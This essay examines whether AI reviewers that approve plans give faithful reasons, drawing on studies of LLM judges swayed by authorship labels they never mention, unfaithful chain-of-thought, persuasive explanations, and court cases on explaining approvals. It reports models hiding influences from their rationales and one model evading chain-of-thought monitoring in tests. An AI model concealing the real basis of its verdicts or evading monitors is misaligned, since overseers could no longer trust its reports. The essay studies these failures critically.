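Experiments in which models judge work by people or other models are closer to plan approval than exam questions are. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They labelled each text, for instance as written by an expert, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories.

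The table gives some of their results. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert or unknown author | Answers | 18 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
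| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Answers | 3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Male or female author | Answers | 2 | 0% |

The first row is the closest to the label on the housing-benefit file. An expert's authorship is some evidence that a factual answer is correct, so GPT-4o's preference may be reasonable, but its rationales never mentioned authorship as a reason. The omission in the last row is harmless because the label had almost no effect. In the fourth row, Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity although it barely affected the verdicts. Someone searching the rationales for bias would therefore have worried about ethnicity and missed much larger effects.

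These judges are now old models, and the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. Across all the labels, the shifts were larger for stories than for factual answers (23 points on average against 18), and the rationales for stories mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%). Approving a plan is also partly a matter of opinion, so the story results suggest that hidden influences may be stronger in plan approvals than in factual judgments.

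An obvious remedy is to make the judge give its reasons before its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three judging procedures on five small open-weight models. The judges chose between two summaries with nearly the same content, labelled as the work of a language model or of an older kind of program. In the plain procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it evaluated the summaries on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the strictest, it wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and could not change them afterwards. It then had to score the summaries from the notes alone before giving a verdict.

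In one test, the researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then revealed the correct ones. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases under the plain procedure and 76% to 82% with the criteria, but only 5% to 22% with locked notes. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The judges were slightly more likely to favour the padded version with the criteria than under the plain procedure, perhaps because the padding looked like completeness.

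The study is weaker evidence against reasoning before the verdict than it seems. In the printed prompt for the second procedure, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the judges may not have written out any reasoning beforehand. With locked notes, the judges also declared most of the near-identical pairs a tie, which left fewer verdicts for a label to change. A reviewer that must approve or reject a plan cannot declare a tie. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

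Locking the evidence is still promising. The city could have one run of the reviewer write notes with quotations from the file, then have a second run reach the verdict from the notes alone. If the notes left out the legal team's label, the label could affect the verdict only by influencing what the first run wrote down.

### When the reasoning is needed to reach the answer

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments prove too little, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any short account of a decision leaves something out, and an official who gives four of her six reasons can still describe those four accurately. This defence of brief reasoning is fair but weaker when the missing reason mattered most, as the label did for the housing-benefit rule.

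Models also depend on their written reasoning more for some tasks than for others. Young describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, put mistakes into them and paraphrased them, and found that the effect on the models' answers varied substantially by task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer after such changes, which suggests that they did not always need the text they had written.

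Models probably do need to write out their reasoning for a long calculation. To decide whether the rule would still pay for itself if the self-employed were exempt, the reviewer has to work out the reduced savings and then subtract the running costs. If it cannot do this in one step, it has to write down the intermediate figures, and a mistake in them would carry through to the result. But a model can follow a label without any intermediate steps, so it does not have to write the label down. Experiments with planted hints therefore test the kind of influence that is easiest to leave out, and may underestimate how faithful a model's reasoning is when it does a calculation.

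Some methods guarantee that the written steps produced the answer. Young cites work by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs. This would suit the calculation of savings and costs, but it would not settle whether the savings justify a late payment.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length generally did better but were not entirely faithful. The city could run a similar test by asking the reviewer in one run whether to suspend payments during checks, and in a separate run whether to keep paying. If the reviewer answered yes to both, at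 least one set of reasons would not explain its answer.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, although the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

### What explanations do to their readers

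A councillor who receives one rationale cannot see what would have happened with a different file, so she has to decide from the text whether to accept the verdict. An explanation helps her if it makes her better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, rather than just persuading her to accept more of both.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, before language models commonly wrote explanations. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer reviews, classify book reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. About 100 people completed the task in each condition. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words, and for the law-school questions it was a short argument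 written by a person.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with the highlighted words. Explanations generally made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people 5 points more accurate when the system was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

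Palod and colleagues ran a similar study with explanations from language models. They gave each of 125 people eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different with the answers.

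| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Chains of thought and arguments written afterwards both raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. Acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed with the chain of thought and rose by less than 4 points with the later argument. The abstract says that both make people accept answers whether or not they are right, which these figures do not support very well. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so small differences could be due to chance. That includes the most hopeful result, a 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers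 when people saw arguments on both sides.

The participants' ratings are a clearer cause for concern. A second model wrote the later arguments to support an answer it had not produced. Yet participants rated these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own chain of thought. If councillors react the same way, they will prefer a rationale written after the fact to a record of the reviewer's own reasoning.

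*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view. The explanations it tested made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People who saw only a prediction were fairly good at relying on it more when it was right. People were worse at this when they also saw an explanation, because explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This last comparison was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated.

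*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found nearly the opposite with law-school admission questions. When the model's answer was wrong, people who also saw a language model's explanation recovered from the mistake 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with an explanation and 48.5% without one. The reported statistics imply a sample of only 80 to 90 people, so the true gain could be considerably smaller.

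These results may differ because readers can check some explanations more easily than others. A law-school question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A school leaver reading an explanation of a hard physics problem has much less to compare it with. This cannot be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit on the same kind of law-school question. But their explanations were at most two sentences long and may have given readers too little to check.

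Readers often don't check what an AI system tells them, even when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the sources a system links to, though it describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find errors in a model's reasoning. Those who agreed with the model's verdict tended to miss the errors and still reported that they trusted it.

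A model's arguments can change people's minds even on questions of common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to everyday questions. Arguments for or against an answer shifted these ratings, and they shifted ratings given by language models even more. The city should therefore not assume that a second model reading the rationale would be harder to persuade than a councillor.

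### A councillor who sees only the rationale

Suppose a councillor receives the original three-part rationale for the housing-benefit rule. She checks the 2% error rate against the test results and finds it correct. This may make her more confident in the approval, although the reviewer would almost always have approved the rule at 6% as well. She could check every claim in the rationale without learning that the approval had depended mostly on the legal team's label.

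The longer rationale, written to meet the adequacy standard, would give her more claims to compare with the file. If she compares them, she is much like the people who answered law-school questions. She is closer to the school leavers with the physics problems if she only reads the rationale, and a fluent defence of a bad rule could then easily convince her.

The city could also ask the reviewer for the best case against the rule and show her both texts. The evidence for this comes from one small study, but the second text would take little effort to produce and would probably mention the 15% error rate even if the approval left it out. It would not reveal the influence of the label, because the label is not an argument against the rule.

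She would need the results of the reruns to learn about the label. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they could see inconsistencies in its explanations. A note that approvals fell from 90 to 40 when the city removed the label might have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested such a note.

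## Approvals for which the law requires reasons

A lender must explain a refusal, but the CFPB's comments on Regulation B confirm that it can announce an approval simply by handing over the money. US federal agencies work under a similar rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 555(e)) requires an agency that denies a written request to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. The section does not require reasons for granting a request. Other parts of the Act require reasons for most new rules and for decisions after formal hearings, so the difference between denials and approvals matters mainly for applications that agencies handle informally.

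Courts and legislatures require reasons for some approvals, usually because the approval harms someone other than the applicant. By analogy, an AI reviewer would have to explain some of the plans it approves as well as those it rejects.

### Who an approval burdens

The usual argument for requiring reasons for refusals but not for approvals is that people need reasons to contest a decision that goes against them. A borrower who gets her loan has nothing to contest, so explaining the approval would be a waste of effort.

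According to the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), English planning law required councils to give reasons for refusing planning permission because the applicant could appeal. Until 2003, no statutory rule made them give reasons for granting it.

The argument depends on approvals burdening nobody. That is roughly true of credit card approvals, but planning permission granted to a landowner may leave his neighbour living beside a building site. She lacks the right of appeal that a refused applicant has. She can ask a court to review whether the permission was lawful, but without the council's reasons she may be unable to tell whether it made a legal error.

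From 2003, councils had to summarise their reasons for granting planning permission. One judge explained that the duty was introduced because the public, who had first been allowed and then encouraged to take part in planning decisions, resented not being told why the council had rejected their views. The government abolished the duty in June 2013 as "burdensome and unnecessary", partly because planning officers' reports usually gave far more detail than the summaries. Since 2014, however, a council officer who grants a permission must record their reasons and any alternatives they considered and rejected.

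The case for explaining only refusals is weaker still when an AI reviewer checks plans. The applicant is a planning model that can replace a rejected plan in minutes, while other people bear the consequences of an approved one. A duty to explain only rejections would also give whoever tunes the reviewer a small incentive to let it approve more plans, since there would be no explanation of an approval for anyone to criticise.

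### Approvals given without reasons

The US Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane motorway through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Federal law let him fund a road through a park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. He announced his approval of the route in 1968 and of the whole project in 1969, but never explained why the road could not go around the park or through a tunnel.

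Local residents and conservation groups sued. The government defended the approval with affidavits written for the lawsuit, and two lower courts accepted them. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the affidavits as "post hoc" rationalizations, citing *Chenery*. It sent the case back to the trial court to review the approval on the full record the Secretary had when he made it.

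*Overton Park* gives limited support to a duty to explain approvals, because the Court held that the statutes did not require the Secretary to make formal findings. But because he had made none, the trial court could require the officials involved to testify about their reasoning. The usual limit on such questioning protects officials who made findings at the time of the decision. By October 1970, his department had issued an order requiring formal findings for future approvals of roads through parks.

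The Court also explained why the Secretary could not just compare costs and benefits. The public already owns a park and nobody lives there, so a route through it will nearly always be cheaper and displace fewer people. If those factors had counted equally with preserving the park, the law protecting parks would have been pointless. The housing-benefit rule raises a similar problem. The self-employed are a small group, so comparing total savings with total costs will tend to favour a rule that harms them. But Congress gave parks special protection, and nothing in the invented example gives self-employed claimants the same.

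The *Dover* case also began with an unexplained approval. A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected landscape outside Dover, where national policy allows major development only in exceptional circumstances. The developer also proposed a hotel and conference centre nearby and offered £5 million to restore historic fortifications. The council's planning officers recommended approval in a report of about 135 pages, but with only 365 homes in the protected valley, to spare its most exposed part. They also wanted conditions to make sure the hotel would be built.

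The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still be profitable enough to go ahead. The developer's consultants said it would reduce the land value from £5.85 million to minus £3.03 million. After a meeting of about three and a half hours, the councillors approved all 521 homes. The formal permission ran to more than 50 pages and contained 183 conditions, but no statement of reasons.

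Environmental regulations required the council to publish its "main reasons and considerations", and the council admitted that it had not done so. It argued that a court should merely declare the breach and let it supply the reasons later. The UK Supreme Court cancelled the permission instead. The minutes gave the views of three councillors who supported the scheme, but even if the majority shared them, they left three important points unexplained:

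- The councillors feared that fewer homes would make the scheme unviable, but did not explain why they preferred the developer's consultants to their own advisers.
- They expected trees and other screening to minimise the damage to the landscape, although their officers thought screening would be largely ineffective.
- They relied on the economic benefits, including the hotel, but the permission did not oblige the developer to build one.

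The council might not have needed a separate statement of reasons if the councillors had followed their officers' recommendation, because a court can usually infer that they adopted the reasons in the officers' report. The approval became hard to understand when they departed from the recommendation. An AI reviewer could adopt an independent analyst's reasons by reference, but adopting the planning model's reasons would be more like a council approving a scheme for the reasons the developer gave when promoting it.

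### Taking the applicant's word

A council employs planning officers, so it can ask someone other than the developer about a scheme. An approver that relies only on the applicant may give full reasons without having checked any of them.

In 2015 the Options Clearing Corporation, which handles the settlement of all listed US options trades, asked the SEC to approve a plan to raise its reserves. It had $25 million and wanted another $222 million immediately, plus a promise of $117 million in an emergency. The five exchanges that owned the company would provide the money and in return receive dividends from the fees its customers paid. The company had previously refunded all unused fees to customers, but under the plan about half would go to the owners. Rival exchanges and trading firms objected that the dividends were far too generous.

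The SEC could approve the plan only if it found that the plan met the requirements of the securities laws. It decided that the dividends were reasonable because the company's board, with help from "independent outside financial experts", had determined that they were. In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was not satisfied because the SEC had not explained in its order who the experts were, how it knew they were independent, or what they had analysed. The SEC had apparently neither identified the experts nor seen their work.

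The SEC replied that it had trusted the company's decision-making process, which included negotiations between directors representing the owners and directors representing customers. But only four of the nine customer directors had voted for the plan. The owners sat on the board and would receive the dividends, while the rival exchanges had no seats. The court also thought that if a respectable process were enough, the SEC would have to approve almost anything the company proposed.

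The SEC's order also misdescribed the plan. If the owners paid in the emergency money and the company did not repay it within two years, refunds to customers would end permanently but dividends could resume. Opponents called this unfair. The SEC did not answer the objection in its order, which at one point wrongly stated that both payments would end. The mistake suggested that the SEC may not have understood the feature it was approving. A similar mistake in an AI reviewer's rationale would be just as revealing, and anyone with the plan could find it.

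The D.C. Circuit held that the SEC should have "critically reviewed" the company's analysis or done its own. An approver can therefore use the applicant's figures, but must know where they came from and whether they are sound. The court sent the plan back to the SEC without suspending it, because undoing it in the meantime would be disruptive and the SEC might be able to approve it again.

After a second review, the SEC (2019) rejected the plan in February 2019, three years after approving it. The company had to show that the plan met the legal requirements, and it had not done so, though the SEC did not find that the plan was bad. The SEC lacked enough information to find that the company had followed its own rules on notifying rival exchanges, or that the plan did not place an unnecessary burden on competition. In *Chenery*, the SEC reached the same result again with better reasons. Here,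 checking the applicant's claims led to a different decision, although one case can't show how often that would happen.

### Approvals that courts left in place

Courts do not always demand this much. In July 2004 the European Commission approved a merger of Sony's and Bertelsmann's recorded-music businesses. Impala, an association of independent record labels, challenged the approval, arguing that five large companies already shared 80% of the market, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice confirms first European Commission decision on Sony BMG merger*. A lower EU court annulled the approval in 2006.

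In *Bertelsmann AG and Sony Corporation of America v Impala* (2008), the companies argued on appeal that a court could never annul a merger approval because of inadequate reasons. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument but allowed the appeal. It found the Commission's reasons adequate because they showed its reasoning in a way that let Impala challenge it. The court sent the case back to the lower court. The Commission had already approved the merger a second time, in October 2007.

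The judgment limits two of the demands in the English and American cases. First, the Commission did not have to explain in its decision why it had abandoned the objections it had formally sent to the companies, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008). Second, the lower court had set too high a standard for the companies' evidence, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Sony Corporation of America and Sony BMG Music Entertainment Win Landmark Appeal* (2008). An approver that must check an applicant's evidence therefore does not have to presume that the evidence is false.

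The strongest recent ruling in favour of agencies that approve projects concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency that authorised the railway had defined those effects too narrowly. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that the agency did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time and place.

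Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that five justices joined an opinion summing up judicial review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in one word, "Deference". They held that courts should not micromanage the scope or detail of an agency's environmental study, so long as the agency's choices are "reasonable and reasonably explained". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether this clarified the old standard, modified it or created a new one. A court that finds a fault the agency must correct need not always suspend the approval, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

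*Seven County* gives agencies more freedom to decide what to study, but it still requires a reasonable explanation. An agency that took an applicant's word on a central question would probably still fail judicial review, because it would have no analysis of its own to explain. The case might let an AI reviewer leave out remote effects of the housing-benefit rule, such as changes in rents across the city. It gives much less support for leaving out the 15% error rate for self-employed claimants, which is a direct effect of the rule.

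### Disagreements in medicine reviews

Medicines regulators must explain approvals even if nobody sues. An approval gives the manufacturer what it wanted, but patients who had no part in the application bear the risk that the medicine will harm them or fail to work.

In the United States, 21 U.S.C. 355(l)(2) requires the Food and Drug Administration to publish review documents for medicines it approves, including any disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. EU law requires a public assessment report that includes the reasons for an opinion in favour of a medicine.

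The American rule requires the agency to disclose disagreements within its review team and explain how it resolved them, which the court cases mostly do not require. Suppose a statistician thinks a trial was too small to prove a benefit, but a doctor on the same team finds the results convincing. If the agency approved the medicine and published only a single agreed statement, that statement could leave out the statistician's doubt. Under the American rule, another doctor could read about the doubt, see why the agency approved the medicine anyway, and prescribe it more carefully. In the Sony case, the European Commission had no such duty to account for the objections it abandoned.

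A city that uses an AI reviewer can easily lose the record of disagreements like this. In the invented test of the legal team's label, the reviewer approved the original file in 90 of 100 runs and rejected it in 10. If the city keeps only one of the 90 approvals, a councillor will not know about the other verdicts. The 10 rejections come from the same model as the approvals and may be partly due to chance, so they are not equivalent to dissent by one expert in 10. But if several of them cite the error rate for self-employed claimants, the approval should address that objection.

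### If the planning model supplied the 2%

The original housing-benefit rationale does not state where its figures came from. Suppose the planning model chose the 5,000 past claims, ran the test and reported that the rule wrongly suspended 2% of them, and the reviewer copied that figure into its rationale. The reviewer would then have done what the SEC did in *Susquehanna*. The figure would be accurate for the test, but the reviewer would not have checked whether the test was fair.

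One check would be to compare the test with the city's records. Self-employed people made 4% of the claims in the test. Suppose they make 10% of all claims the city receives, and the rule's error rate for each group stays the same.

| | In the test | With the city's real mix of claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed claims | 200 | 500 |
| Wrongly suspended | 30 | 75 |
| Other claims | 4,800 | 4,500 |
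| Wrongly suspended | 70 | 66 |
| Overall error rate | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rule would then make about 40% more errors than the rationale suggests, and more than half of them would affect the self-employed. This could happen even if the planning model wasn't designed to mislead anyone. It might have used the claims that were easiest to obtain, which may have included few people with complicated incomes. A reviewer that only counted the wrongful suspensions in the test again would also get 2% and miss the problem.

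The longer rationale, which met the adequacy standard, is also vulnerable. It answers the objection about self-employed claimants, but its error rates come from the test and its savings figure from the cost estimate. If the planning model produced both, the reviewer's argument, though careful, relies on the proposer's figures. The estimated savings are €400,000 and the running costs €300,000, so the rule would save nothing overall if the true savings were a quarter lower. To satisfy *Susquehanna*, the reviewer would have to examine how the planning model calculated the savings or make its own estimate.

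A reviewer built on the same language model as the planning model may miss the same errors. The city would do better to give the reviewer access to records that the planning model did not select, and to have ordinary software redo the calculations.

The original rationale has more mixed results under the other demands. It fails under *Dover*, as under *State Farm*, because it does not answer the note in the file. Its claim that the city can withdraw the rule within a day may have the same fault as the councillors' reliance on the hotel. If the plan does not require anyone to monitor the rule or give anyone the power to withdraw it, the reviewer has relied on a safeguard that the plan does not guarantee.

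*Impala* is less strict about objections. If the reviewer itself raised the disparity in its preliminary reasoning and later dropped the point, the rationale would not have to explain why. But it would still have to give people affected by the approval enough information to challenge it. A group representing self-employed claimants could do little with the "2%" figure unless it also obtained the test results.

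Under the American medicines rule, the city would have to publish any disagreement among its reviewers about the disparity and how it was resolved. If the note came from the planning model or a claimants' group, it would be an objection instead of a dissent. Under *Dover*, the reviewer would then have to answer it only if it raised a main issue.

### The cost of explaining every approval

A city that required all this for every approval might gain little from using AI reviewers. If its reviewer approved 400 plans a day and a member of staff needed three minutes to read each rationale, reading them all would take 20 hours a day, and checking the figures would take more time. Most of the plans might be trivial, such as moving a batch of reminder letters from Monday to Tuesday.

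In *Oakley*, an earlier English case about a development on protected land, one judge similarly worried that a duty on councillors to explain permissions might deter people from volunteering for council work and slow the planning system. In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court replied that councillors must already have rational grounds for their decisions, so the only question is when they must disclose those grounds. If officers' reports or other public documents already make the reasons clear, the council need not write them out again.

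The reply does not fully apply to a language model, which can write a rationale without doing the checks it describes. The city therefore has to pay for the checks as well as the text, and the checks may cost far more, especially if the reviewer has to produce its own cost estimate.

The duty can instead depend on what is at stake. In *Dover*, the court said that English common law typically requires reasons for a planning permission when a council approves a project against substantial public opposition and its officers' advice, and the project departs in a major way from the development plan or another important policy. The court did not need to decide this point, because the environmental regulations already required reasons. If one in 20 of the city's plans met conditions like these, staff would have 20 rationales to read each day, which would take one hour.

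The court accepted that its approach left some uncertainty about which cases would qualify. That uncertainty matters more if the AI reviewer decides which approvals need a full explanation, because a reviewer that overlooks an objection may also classify the plan as routine. Ordinary software could instead check some of the conditions, such as whether the file contains an objection, whether an earlier reviewer rejected the plan, or whether the plan can stop anyone's payments. The housing-benefit rule would meet the first and third conditions even if the reviewer never read the note.

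A threshold for each plan can still miss harm that builds up over many approvals. The city might approve 30 small changes in a year, each adding one document that self-employed claimants have to provide. No single change would seem to need much explanation, but together they could make benefits very hard to claim. Someone would have to examine the small approvals together to notice this, and the reviewer's rationales would help only if they recorded who each change affected.
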